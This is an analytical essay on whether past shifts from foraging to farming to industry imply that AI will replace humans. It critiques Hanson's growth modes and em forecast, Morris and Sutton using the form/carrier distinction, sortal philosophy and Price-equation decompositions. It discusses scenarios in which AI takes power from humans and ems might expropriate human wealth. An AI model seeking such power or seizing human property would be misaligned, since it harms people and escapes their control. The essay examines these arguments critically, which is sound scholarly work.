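# Do past changes in how people lived show that AI will replace people? Social forms and their carriers in AI succession arguments

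## The argument from farming and industry to the replacement of humans

A succession argument is an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace humanity as the dominant kind of agent on Earth. Some succession arguments start from general claims about intelligence and power, and others start from history. Humans lived by foraging for most of their past. Later, most lived by farming, and over the last few centuries a growing share has lived by industry. After each change, the people who kept the older way of life became a shrinking remnant. Some writers infer that humans themselves will be the remnant after the next change, with AI doing most of the world's work.

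Whether that follows depends on what the earlier changes removed, which two terms help to describe. A *social form* is a way of organising life and production, such as foraging, farming or industry. A *carrier* is a person, or another agent, whose activity keeps a social form going. A woman who digs wild tubers and snares hares is a carrier of foraging. If she sows barley, she becomes a carrier of farming as well. If she later stops foraging, foraging has lost a carrier although nobody has died or moved away. The definition includes other agents because the writers discussed below expect machines to do most of the work in the next form.

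People lived by foraging for wild plants and animals from the time of the first humans, some two million years ago, until roughly 10,000 years ago, when people in a few regions began to plant crops and herd animals. Farming then supported most of humanity until industry took hold, first in England, a few hundred years ago. According to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, most foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50 people and most farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, while most people now live in metropolitan regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Older ways of life continued alongside newer ones, and a few people still forage.

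### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, also tried to put the sequence into an equation by fitting curves to 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, from two million BC to the present. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, reasoning that people long lived close to subsistence and output therefore rose roughly with their numbers. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its oldest entries with population estimates based largely on genetics.

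A growth mode, in this model, is a process that doubles output at a steady interval. Hanson first tried simply adding several such processes together. Four of them matched the data with an average error of 1.8%, whereas a single smoothly accelerating curve missed by 10% and shot up to infinity in 2004. That is some support for thinking of history as a few distinct modes. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to nothing recognisable, and seemed to be there only to smooth the passage into industry. So Hanson turned to a formula with an adjustable changeover:

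C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In this formula, x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a is a number that he estimated separately for each transition. When a equals 1, the two outputs add up. When a is large, the total stays close to the larger output, and the economy switches abruptly once the new mode produces more. When a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. Three modes were now enough, with an average error of 1.7%.

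| Mode | Doubling time | Date when it began to dominate world product | Value of a at the changeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

The gap between 2.4 and 0.094 is easier to understand through growth rates. The economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When farming's output was twice that of hunting, farming's growth rate had 84% of the weight, whereas industry's had only 52% when its output was twice that of farming.

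Hanson interprets a value above 1 as a sign that the new mode substituted for the old, and a value below 1 as a sign that it complemented the old. On this reading, farming mostly substituted for hunting, while industry complemented farming. Hanson kept both findings in the later version of the paper. His explanation is that hunting and farming competed for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farms better technology.

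The model's claim that farming substituted for hunting doesn't show that farmers replaced hunters. Its data are totals of output, which would be the same whether the farmers' parents had foraged or farmed. Hanson's explanation also suggests otherwise, at least in part. Competition for land is compatible with farmers driving foragers off, but two ways of life compete for labour only where the same people could do either. Similarly, in the account of industry, workers leave the fields for other jobs.

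Each mode in the table grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it. If another mode arrives with a similar jump, world product would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this change likely within a century. The forecast has since changed. In the December 2000 version, Hanson gave a doubling time in days. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a much milder restatement, in which the transition comes some time in the next few centuries, takes about a decade, and leads to an economy that doubles every few months or faster.

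*A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt its author knows of to ask whether a still faster mode could follow industry. The attempt is fragile, partly because the table contains only two changeovers. When Hanson gave his preferred model only the data up to 1900, it forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. The simple sum, which he likes less, forecast 35-fold growth. Because industry does not overtake the old mode until 2020, he also has to count much of the modern non-farming economy as part of the old mode. The data for early periods are also poor. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a commenter who had built a long-run growth model called the data "so bad" that the mathematics may add little to an ordinary verbal argument. Hanson himself called the suggestions fantastic.

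### Two sentences in *The Age of Em*

The growth paper barely discusses who would do the work in the next mode. Hanson covers that at length in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model built from a detailed scan of a particular human brain, and it processes signals in the same way as that brain. A good enough em would talk, remember and work much as the scanned person did. Because it would be software, its owner could also copy it or run it faster. Hanson expects the typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, and the em economy to double every month or so. Billions of ems, perhaps trillions, would live in a few very dense cities, and most would be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs.

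In the book's opening chapter, Hanson reviews the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and draws the general lesson that "people who adopted these new ways of life quickly displaced and dominated" those who kept to the old ways. A few pages later, he forecasts that "just as foragers and subsistence farmers are marginalized by our industrial world", humans will not be the main inhabitants of the em era.

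These sentences divide winners from losers differently. In the first, people win or lose depending on whether they took up the new way of life, so a forager who started farming would count among the winners. In the second, people are on the losing side because they are human. An ordinary person in the em era who admires the new economy, invests in it and would gladly work in it still lives at its edge. Hanson links the two comparisons with the words "just as". In his next chapter he returns to the first version, and expects those who fully engage with the next era's methods to marginalise those who resist. That prediction gives no reason to expect willing people to be marginalised too.

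Hanson could answer that an em starts as a scan of somebody's brain, so the people who are scanned are the adopters. The parallel would then hold for perhaps a thousand people, but nearly everyone else would be excluded, however much they wanted to take part.

Hanson is also more careful about the past than the "just as" sentence suggests. In the same book, he judges that people shared the gains from farming fairly widely, since many of the new farmers were foragers who had switched and who interbred with incoming farmers, and that they shared the gains from industry more widely still. He then says that his em scenario breaks with this trend. So the history he describes is one of increasing inclusion, and the exclusion of humans from the em economy has to come from his assumptions about ems.

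He also does not predict extinction. In his scenario, humans live far from the em cities, and most live in comfortable retirement on investment income. Humans owned everything the em economy grew out of, and he hopes ems will leave them their property because ems will depend on the same laws and financial institutions.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), thought that the wealth humans keep also spoiled the comparison with foragers. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, he argued, nobody would call them marginal, even if they never ran a company. They would be outnumbered but in charge. He's right that "marginal" combines several measures. Hanson's humans lose their dominance in population and output but keep, at least at first, a great deal of wealth, which real foragers did not. Caplan was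 less sure that the wealth would last. Ems live through millennia in one human year, and he calculated that even a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each em generation comes to around 40% per human year.

### Ian Morris and the hunter-gatherer

Ian Morris, a historian and classicist at Stanford, gave a more dramatic version of the argument to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023. He came to it through an index of social development that he had built for his book *Why the West Rules—For Now* to compare East and West over thousands of years. On this index, all the change from the ice age to the present came to about 900 points. When he extended recent rates of growth by one more century, the index reached about 5,000. He found the result mind-boggling, and decided that picturing the future as a scaled-up present, with bigger cities and more energy, would miss the point. We can't know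 what to ask about that future, any more than people five centuries ago could have known what to ask about the present.

Wiblin offered Morris a simpler figure: at 3.5% growth a year, the world economy would be about 30 times larger in a hundred years. In reply, Morris imagined a visitor telling an ice-age hunter-gatherer that output would rise 30-fold. No foraging society could produce that much, so the rise would mean the end of foraging. "Your entire world is going to be annihilated", the visitor explains. Villages, new diseases, chiefs, kings and days behind a plough would replace small bands that were always on the move and had hardly any hierarchy. Morris thinks a similar rise implies something as drastic for people now, and he expects the boundaries of humanity as we know it to come to an end, probably within the next hundred years.

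Throughout his vivid example, Morris addresses the hunter-gatherer as "you", and it is "you" who will settle down, get the diseases and work the fields. Over the real span of time, "you" must mean the hunter-gatherer's descendants, but in his story a social form still perishes and its carriers go on to carry another. They may well have hated the change, but they were still human at the end, and nothing in the example stretches or crosses the boundaries of humanity. Morris needs other support for that part of the forecast, which he draws from his views on machine intelligence and a separate argument from the fate of the Neanderthals.

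He doesn't treat the trend as a law, either. He told Wiblin that development has stalled or fallen for centuries at a time in many places, and he put nuclear war first among the threats that could cut the trend short.

### The argument, step by step

Neither Hanson nor Morris sets out his reasoning as a list of premises. The inference that the two share looks roughly like this:

1. In each era the dominant social form gave way to a more productive one.
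2. AI is the basis of the next, more productive form.
3. Each time, the new form displaced the people who had carried the old one.
4. So the AI-based form will displace the people who carry the present one, namely humans.

Premise 1 generalises from two cases, or three if one counts the arrival of humans, as Hanson does. Premise 2 is a guess, as Hanson says himself. A reader could reject either. But even if both are true, and AI is about to do to industry what industry did to farming, the conclusion about people still depends entirely on premise 3, which is the suspect step.

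The argument uses the word "displaced" in two senses. A coachman who becomes a taxi driver has been displaced by the car in the sense that he has lost his trade, but he still has his house, his children and an income. A family that loses its valley to settlers has been displaced in another sense, because other people now live where it lived. Premise 3 is obviously true in the first sense, since where farming took over, people who had lived by foraging, or their children, stopped doing so. But the conclusion needs something much closer to the second sense, because the fear about AI is that something else will take the place of humans. Showing that the premise is true in the first sense therefore doesn't establish the conclusion.

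In its shortest form the objection is this: foragers could become farmers, so the form went and the people stayed.

Caplan's objection about ownership comes close to this point, but he accepts the forager as an example of someone who lost out and denies only that Hanson's humans resemble him. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a memetics blog, argues that Hanson confuses cultural and genetic inheritance when he calls AIs our descendants. The two lines of descent are different, and one can flourish while the other ends. The same distinction applies to the past eras, because people pass on foraging and farming mainly by teaching, while people themselves descend through DNA.

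The objection's success depends partly on whether most foragers actually took up farming, since showing that they could does not show that they did. If farmers instead had more children, spread out and took the land, then much of premise 3 would also be true in the settlers' sense, at least for farming. This would support the succession argument only weakly, because the farmers were human too, and one group of humans replacing another is thin evidence about what happens to humans in general. Even if the objection succeeded completely, it would not show that people are safe. It would only remove the farming and industrial revolutions as evidence that a new form gets rid of the old form's carriers. Whether people could carry a form built on AI, as foragers could carry farming, is a separate question, and an economy that runs on software may need much less human labor than farming did.

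### Richard Sutton's case does without the eras

The objection has no force against someone who never appealed to the eras in the first place. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), interviewed such a person. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He regards succession as inevitable, for four reasons:

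1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton doesn't mention foragers, farmers or factories in any of these four steps. Later in the interview he describes great stages, but these are stages of the universe (dust, stars, life, and now designed beings). He uses them to explain why people might feel proud of the change, after he has completed his case for expecting it. Evidence that every forager took up farming and lost nothing by it would therefore not weaken any of the four steps. His conclusion is also wider than that of the argument from eras, since he expects power to pass either to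 digital intelligence or to augmented humans.

Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps, but added that succession could take many forms, some of them bad. The fourth step is probably the best one to challenge, because it is the only one that connects intelligence to power, and Sutton gives no evidence for it. A few minutes later he remarks that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. If so, power among humans depends on much besides intelligence, such as who holds office and who commands the army, and Sutton would need to explain why those things would stop mattering once the most intelligent party is a machine. He might answer that the gap in intelligence would be far larger than any gap between people, but that is an argument about superintelligence, and the history of farming is irrelevant to it.

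## Replacing a way of life and replacing the people who live it

In a hypothetical valley, 900 people forage and 100 farm. Centuries later, nine in ten of the inhabitants farm, so farming has become dominant by share of population. The foragers may have taken up farming, or the farmers may have driven them out, and the two head counts are consistent with either. The third premise of the argument from past eras depends on which happened.

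### Five ways for farming to take over the valley

At least five processes could have produced the traveller's second count. The table describes each in its pure form.

| Route | What happens | Who is alive afterwards | Whose descendants they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Foragers take up farming within their own lifetimes | The same people | Mostly the foragers' |
| Generational turnover | The foragers' children farm, while the parents go on foraging until they die | The children | Mostly the foragers' |
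| Differential growth | Farmers leave more descendants than foragers do | Both groups, with many more farmers than before | Mostly the first farmers' |
| Absorption by intermarriage | Foragers marry farmers, and the couples bring up their children to farm | People of mixed ancestry | Both groups', in proportions that depend on who marries whom |
| Population replacement | Farmers from elsewhere take the land, and the foragers leave, flee or die at their hands | The newcomers, and any foragers who survive elsewhere | In the valley, mostly the newcomers' |

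Two of these routes can produce almost the same numbers of farmers and foragers with opposite family histories. Suppose first that the valley's population stays level and that, in every generation, half the children of foragers take up farming. The number of foragers falls from 900 to 450, then 225, then about 112. After three generations, or roughly 75 years, 89% of the inhabitants farm. If the two groups haven't intermarried, 90% of the inhabitants still descend from the original foragers.

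Now suppose that nobody ever switches. The foragers have just enough children to keep their numbers steady, and the farmers grow by 1% a year. The farmers catch up after about 220 years and number 8,100 after about 440. Farmers again make up 90% of the population, but this time only 10% of the inhabitants descend from the original foragers. The valley still has 900 foragers, none of whom has lost a home or died early, and they are a small minority only because the farmers multiplied.

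This second history assumes that the valley can feed 9,000 people. If land runs short, fields will spread over the hunting grounds, and the foragers will have to farm, leave or go hungry. Differential growth can therefore start peacefully and end in population replacement.

Real histories combine these routes. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) describes what happened to the Casiguran Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, between the 1960s and the 1990s. Many thousands of immigrants moved into their area, the forest and its game dwindled, and death rates rose. Some Agta had their land seized, and there were murders and kidnappings. Those who remained hunted less and worked more for wages, which is conversion. A third of the women of childbearing age married men from outside the group, which is absorption, and another third left to find work. This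 left many Agta men with nobody to marry, and most of the Agta populations eventually died out as separate groups. A woman who married out may well have grandchildren today who don't think of themselves as Agta, while a man who stayed and kept what he could of the old life may have no grandchildren.

A population can also be replaced while its way of life continues. Zhang and Mace cite ancient DNA showing that the inhabitants of the early Saqqaq settlement in Greenland were not directly related to the Arctic peoples who later replaced them. Both populations lived by hunting.

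### Kinds that a person can leave

Foragers can convert to another way of life because a person can stop being a forager. Philosophers discuss this using the term *sortal*, which is roughly a noun for a kind of thing, such as "horse" or "book", that lets people count things of that kind and tell whether they have met the same one again. Adjectives such as "red" and "cold" don't do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals*, John Locke coined the term in 1690 and Peter Strawson revived it in 1959, and philosophers have disagreed about its exact meaning ever since.

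In 1967, David Wiggins drew a useful distinction between phase sortals and substance sortals. A *phase sortal* applies to a thing for part of its existence. "Kitten" is an example, because a kitten that grows up is no longer a kitten but is still the same cat. A *substance sortal* gives the conditions for the thing to exist. If "cat" is a substance sortal, then nothing can stop being a cat and continue to exist as something else.

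"Child" is a phase sortal. "Farmer" isn't quite one, since farming is not a stage of growth, and a stricter classification would probably put it among the restricted sortals, which combine a kind with some further property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a brown dog, which may turn gray without ceasing to exist. Similarly, a woman can stop being a forager and live for another forty years, so "phase sortal" can cover both types of term here.

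Many philosophers would treat "human" differently. Wiggins argues that an individual belongs essentially to its species, so a whale could not stop being a whale and still exist. He also tentatively suggests that "man" might be the most basic kind to which Julius Caesar belonged. Most philosophers of biology agree that species have no essences, meaning that no property makes every whale a whale. That alone doesn't refute Wiggins, because his claim is about what an individual whale could survive. But some critics have used results from the philosophy of biology against that claim too, and others reject essential kinds altogether.

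The most important alternative for the succession argument is that people are fundamentally *persons* rather than humans. On that view, a person might stop being human and still exist. People who expect to be reborn as animals already believe something similar.

The sentences "farmers replaced foragers" and "AIs replaced humans" have the same grammar, but the first can be true without anyone being removed. If thirty foragers take up farming over ten years and give up foraging, farmers have replaced foragers even though nobody has died, been born or moved. AIs could replace humans in this way only if a human could become an AI. Otherwise, a group that went from thirty humans to thirty AIs would have lost thirty people.

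Substance sortals also rule out most of the routes in the table. If nobody can stop being human, conversion to being an AI is impossible. If human parents have human children, generational turnover and intermarriage are impossible too, unless we call AIs our descendants, as Hanson does. That leaves differential growth and population replacement. Foragers could most easily have joined the farmers by changing their own lives or by letting their children do so, and neither route has a counterpart in the AI case. The first would have one, however, if "human" were only a phase and a scanned brain would still be the same person.

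This doesn't mean that people would have to die out. Under differential growth, AIs could become the great majority of agents while eight billion humans went on living, much as the 900 foragers did in the second version of the valley. But it's hard to say what a majority would be, because it's hard to count AIs. Wiggins noticed that we can identify some kinds of things without being able to count them. The Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns he has on his head. Wiggins included "machine" in his list of similar words. If a company runs a million copies of one model, it may have one AI or a million, and AI's share of the population depends entirely on which count we use. Shares of output, land or power would be better measures of whether AI had become dominant.

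### Foragers did not become wheat

The two sentences also differ in that "forager" and "farmer" describe what somebody does, while "human" and "AI" describe what somebody or something is. Foragers who became farmers were still human and used wheat and oxen to make a living. The modern parallel is therefore an industrial worker who comes to live by a social form built on AI, perhaps by directing machines or owning a share in them, rather than a human who becomes an AI.

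A defender of the succession argument can reasonably reply that farming always needed farmers because an ox could pull the plough but couldn't decide when to sow or what to do with the grain. If AI systems could do all the work, including making the decisions, they would be the carriers of the new social form, and people might only receive what it produced. This is a serious possibility, but it depends on a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, and neither the word "replaced" nor the fact that farmers once replaced foragers supports that claim.

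The equivocation is easy to miss because both readings are good English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Two people who rode route 56, one at 10:25 and the other at 12:30, can say they took the same bus, meaning the same route, even though they rode in different vehicles. The ambiguity leads to a mistake only if someone concludes that they rode together.

The word "displaced" has this problem too, as the coachman's case showed. "Dominant" differs slightly. When farming is dominant, most people farm, or most food comes from farms, and a forager can join the majority by starting to farm. When a group is dominant, it has more power than other groups, and outsiders may or may not be able to join it. The Comanche of the North American plains took captives in war, and Zhang and Mace report that these captives and their offspring became Comanche after one or two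 generations. Captives of an equally dominant group that never admitted them would have had a very different future. When the dominant party is another kind of being, outsiders can join only if they can change kinds, however much goodwill there is on either side.

Saying that one group replaced another is incomplete without saying what it replaced them *as*. AIs could replace humans as workers while every human lived in comfort, which is close to what Hanson expects for retired humans. AIs could also replace humans as the group that makes the decisions, or as the inhabitants of the Earth. Farmers replaced foragers as the people who fed themselves from most of the land. In some places farmers also replaced foragers as the inhabitants, but this doesn't follow from the first kind of replacement.

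### Who lived through the change

People sometimes offer the reassurance that humanity survived the farming and industrial revolutions. This could mean that the people alive at the time survived the change, that their descendants did, or that the species did. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim about persons is true of anyone who foraged as a child and farmed as an adult, but it can't be true of the spread of farming as a whole, which took thousands of years. Few people could have noticed it happening. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) remark in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that institutions changed so slowly through most of human history that individuals could hardly perceive the change.

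The claim that the foragers' descendants lived through the change sounds more modest, but it also needs care, because it could mean either that the foragers have *some* living descendants or that their descendants make up most of the population. Suppose a woman forages until she dies and her grandchildren all farm. In one sense, farmers have replaced her, but they are her own grandchildren. If each grandchild's other three grandparents were also foragers, this is generational turnover, and the old population has changed its way of life. If the other three were farmers, she accounts for only a quarter of each grandchild's ancestry. If her descendants then keep marrying people from purely farming families, her share falls to an eighth in the next generation and a sixteenth in the one after. Her line has survived, but most of the ancestry in the valley is now the farmers'. The foragers could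 therefore have some living descendants even in a region where population replacement was nearly complete.

The claim that the human species survived farming is weaker still. It would be true even if farmers had killed every forager on Earth, because the farmers were human. The species' survival is therefore almost no evidence of how the foragers fared.

People who live through a change in their way of life may still leave no descendants, as with an Agta man who gave up hunting for wage labour, never found a wife and had no children.

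Which of the claims is worth asking about depends on how fast the transition happens. Generational turnover takes at least a generation. A reluctant forager could leave farming to her grandchildren, but in the milder version of Hanson's forecast the next transition takes about a decade, and a child born at its start would still be at school when it ended. Adults, such as office workers reluctant to join the AI economy, would therefore have to convert themselves or stay outside the new form until it was already dominant.

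### English in Scotland

Language is a good check on these distinctions because children learn it from the people around them but inherit genes only from their parents. A small conquering elite could change a region's language while barely changing its ancestry, if the subjects or their children adopted the elite's language. A language can also replace another without a new conquest. English replaced Scotland's Celtic languages fairly quickly during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which Zhang and Mace cite as a case where the language changed but the genes mostly didn't.

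In much of Scotland, English speakers replaced speakers of Gaelic, the main Celtic language there, but the English did not replace the Scots. "Gaelic speaker" works like "farmer": a person can stop being one, or can raise children who never become one. That doesn't make the loss trivial or freely chosen. Zhang and Mace point out that nation states put minority cultures under pressure through schooling, literacy and standard speech, and a family may give up its language because keeping it has become too great a disadvantage. They also cite a forecast by linguists that, at the current rate, 90% of languages will be extinct or moribund by the end of this century. This forecast does not imply that 90% of the world's peoples are about to disappear.

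The opposite mistake is also possible. Ancient DNA shows that newcomers of Papuan ancestry massively changed the population of Remote Oceania, the Pacific islands beyond the main Solomons chain. Their languages did not replace the Austronesian languages already spoken there. A linguist who looked only at the languages could have concluded that the population had changed little.

### New Guinea clans that ended when their members moved

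Groups in New Guinea went "extinct" without either a social form or a population coming to an end. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) wanted to test whether customs that benefit a whole group could spread because groups that have them outlast groups that don't. This process would be very slow unless groups disappeared fairly often. New Guinea was a good place to find out how often groups disappear, because small farming groups there fought one another constantly.

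According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans went extinct per 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. The rate was 18% among the Mae Enga of the central highlands, whom the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt studied from 1955. Zhang and Mace cite the same paper for a rate of 10% every 25 years, so the best estimate for the island as a whole is roughly one or two clans in ten per generation.

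If each clan faced the median extinction risk in every generation, half of the existing clans would be gone in about 95 years. According to Turchin, a clan typically ended when it lost a war to a neighbour, and most of its members then scattered and joined other clans in which they had relatives. If everyone in a clan had died when it ended, we would expect the highlands to be nearly empty within a few centuries, unless the surviving clans multiplied very quickly.

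Meggitt estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war. Even so, when a defeated clan ceased to exist as a group with its own name and alliances, most of its members survived. The clans that took them in also grew sweet potatoes and raised pigs, so the survivors kept their way of life.

Gottlob Frege observed in 1884 that the same object can be counted as one pack of cards or as 52 cards. A population can likewise be counted as groups or as people, and the New Guinea rates count groups. They don't show what happened to the people, most of whom joined other groups. Any statistic about the disappearance of tribes, nations or cultures has the same limitation.

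The scattering also explains why customs could vanish with a clan while its members' genes did not. A refugee who joins her cousins' clan passes her genes to her children whatever they believe, but she may give up her old clan's customs within a few years because she now lives among people who do things differently. Richerson and colleagues similarly argue that where people move freely, natural selection between groups has few genetic differences to act on, because migration evens them out. Customs can stay different despite migration if newcomers adopt those of their hosts. Soltis and colleagues could therefore treat the end of a clan as the end of its customs without supposing that anybody had died.

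The rate of group extinction depends heavily on which groups one counts. Turchin explains in *Counterproductive Way of War* that a Mae Enga tribe had seven or eight independent clans, and that the Mae Enga were only one of the dialect groups that made up the Enga. Whole peoples with their own language went extinct at a very slow rate in New Guinea, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. Turchin infers that the fighting was mostly between clans that shared a language, so a defeated family could usually find refuge with people who spoke its language.

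## How to measure adoption and population change separately

When farming spreads by several routes at once, as when newcomers arrive and some locals copy them, even good ancestry data can't fully separate adoption from population change.

### One result, three histories

Imagine a region with 1,000 inhabitants, all of them foragers. Five hundred years later it has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 9,500 farm and 500 forage. At least three histories lead to this result:

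- On route A, nobody arrives from outside. Locals take up farming, and their numbers grow tenfold.
- On route B, 100 farmers arrive at the start, and no local ever copies them. The farmers' numbers grow 95-fold, or about 0.91% a year, while the locals dwindle to 500.
- On route C, 100 farmers arrive and 100 locals soon take up farming too. Each of these groups grows 47.5-fold, or about 0.78% a year, to 4,750 people. The other 900 locals dwindle to 500.

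The example ignores intermarriage, so each inhabitant's ancestry is either wholly local or wholly foreign. At the end, local ancestry is 100% on route A, 5% on route B and 52.5% on route C.

With generations of 25 years, the farmers on route B need only about 2.5 surviving children per couple for this to happen, and the foragers have about 1.9.

### The Price equation

Biologists have a standard way to separate growth from change within families. It comes from George Price, who worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and as a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that Price first used his equation for natural selection and then generalised it to evolutionary change of any kind:

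Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols have these meanings here:

- z is a person's trait at the start, which is 1 if the person farms and 0 if the person forages. Its average, z̄, is therefore the share of people who farm.
- Δz̄ is the change in that share between the start and the end.
- w is the number of descendants the person has in the final population, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Δz is the average trait of the person's descendants minus the person's own trait. If a forager's descendants all farm, Δz is 1.
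- E means the average over everyone in the starting population.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals E(wz) minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when farmers leave more descendants than foragers do.

The first term on the right (the "growth term") measures differential growth, and the second (the "lineage term") measures change within lines of descent.

The derivation is short. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sorts the starting population into types and writes q for a type's share of that population. He then writes q′ for the share of the final population that *descends* from the type, and z′ for the average trait of those descendants. The change in the average trait is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z gives

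Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

and these two sums are the growth term and the lineage term in another notation. It's easy to misread q′. On route C, q′ for the newcomers is 47.5%, although 95% of the final population farms.

For a trait that people either have or lack, both sums have a plain meaning. The growth term is the share of the final inhabitants who descend from the original farmers, minus the original farmers' share of the starting population. The lineage term is the share of the final inhabitants who farm although their ancestors at the start foraged. (One would subtract anybody who had gone the other way, but nobody does in this example.)

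The usual form of the equation does not account for immigrants, as *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) points out. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith derived a more general form in 2008 that does, but for routes B and C it is simpler to count the 100 newcomers as part of the starting population. That population is then 1,100, and 9.1% of it already farms, so the farming share rises by 0.859 rather than 0.95.

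On route B, each farmer has 95 descendants, each forager has half a descendant on average, and w̄ is 10,000/1,100, or about 9.09. The covariance comes to about 7.81. Dividing it by 9.09 gives 0.859, which is the whole of the rise. The same calculation for the other routes gives these results:

| Route | Local ancestry at the end | Rise in farming share | Growth term | Lineage term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
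| A | 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B | 5% | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0 |
| C | 52.5% | 0.859 | 0.384 | 0.475 |

Intermarriage would make the calculation more complicated but still possible. Frank allows a descendant to have more than one ancestor and credits each ancestor with a fraction of that descendant. If a woman who farms has a newcomer father and a local forager mother, she counts half towards the newcomers' growth and half towards change in a local line.

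### How many people converted

On route C, only one in ten locals took up farming, even though more than half of the final population's ancestry is local and the lineage term is larger than the growth term. The region's 4,750 farmers of local descent all descend from the same 100 people.

High local ancestry therefore doesn't show that most people converted. Local ancestry would be 52.5% whether 500 locals took up farming and their descendants multiplied 9.5-fold while the other 500 kept up their numbers, or only ten converted and their descendants multiplied 475-fold. Even route A, with its 100% local ancestry, could have begun with 20 converts, if their descendants grew by about 1.24% a year to reach 9,500 while the other 980 locals dwindled to 500. A geneticist would find complete continuity between the first population and the last, even though most of the original foragers' families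 had become a small minority.

Low local ancestry can mislead in the opposite direction. If all 1,000 locals on route B had taken up farming, and epidemics had then cut their descendants to 500, local ancestry would still be only 5%. Adoption would have been universal among the locals but would have done little to sustain their descendants' numbers.

The final population's ancestry is not enough to work out how many people converted. Growth rates would help, as would remains from the first generations if they included foragers as well as farmers. Soon after the conversions on route C, half of the region's 200 farmers would be of local descent, but 900 of the 1,000 locals would still be foraging. Someone who sampled only the farmers could easily overestimate how many locals had taken up farming.

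The lineage term has the same problem as the ancestry figure because it weights each conversion by the number of descendants that the convert went on to have. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses another version of the equation, which removes that weight:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(z′ − z)

Here w is a person's number of descendants divided by the average number. The last term is a plain average over the starting population, so a convert with 47.5 descendants counts the same as anyone else. On route C, this term is 0.091 (100 converts out of 1,100 people) and the covariance is 0.768.

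Price's own version gives the same two figures if one applies it twice. If the 100 locals convert before any population growth or decline, their conversion raises the farming share by 0.091. The converts then count as farmers, so the remaining rise of 0.768 is all differential growth. Differential growth therefore accounts for 45% of the rise when the 500 years are treated as one step and 89% when they are split into two, although the history is the same.

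Shorter steps also make it possible to separate conversion from generational turnover, but only with records that follow individuals. In *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, a person's fitness is births minus deaths plus one, so survivors count among their own descendants. A forager might have one child and still be alive 25 years later. The average trait of her two "descendants" is one half whether the child farms and she still forages, or she has become a farmer and the child forages. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of each person, which, for industry, cohort studies of workers can supply.

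### Shops, firms and shop assistants

Economists face a similar problem when an industry becomes more productive. Its existing plants may have improved, or better plants may have taken the place of worse ones. The formula that Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, prefer has separate terms for plants that open and plants that close. It also has three terms for plants that continue throughout:

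1. The "within" term adds up each plant's improvement, weighted by the plant's share of output at the start.
2. The "between" term measures how far output shifts towards plants that were already productive at the start.
3. The "cross" term multiplies each plant's improvement by its gain in share.

The cross term is also useful for route C. When the groups are newcomers, converts and other locals instead of plants, the within term is 0.091. It measures conversion itself, and is the only term that measures people changing how they live. The between term is 0.384, for the newcomers' later growth, and the cross term is also 0.384, for the converts' later growth. This is the most informative of the splits because it counts the converts' large families separately, rather than as part of "adoption" or "growth of the farmers".

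Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, applied the same formula to census data on individual US stores. Between 1987 and 1997, when national chains were expanding, labour productivity in US retail grew by about 1.8% a year. By this measure, most of that growth came from replacing stores. New stores contributed 53% and the closure of less productive stores 27%, while stores open in both years contributed 20%.

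Most of the new stores' contribution, however, came from existing firms. Their new branches produced about 43% of the total growth, while entirely new firms produced only about 10%. When a chain opens a better store across town, an existing firm has changed, but store-level statistics count a new entrant. By contrast, about nine tenths of the contribution from closures came from firms that shut down altogether. These figures don't cover what happened to the shop assistants, some of whom may have moved from a closed family shop to the chain store that drove it out of business.

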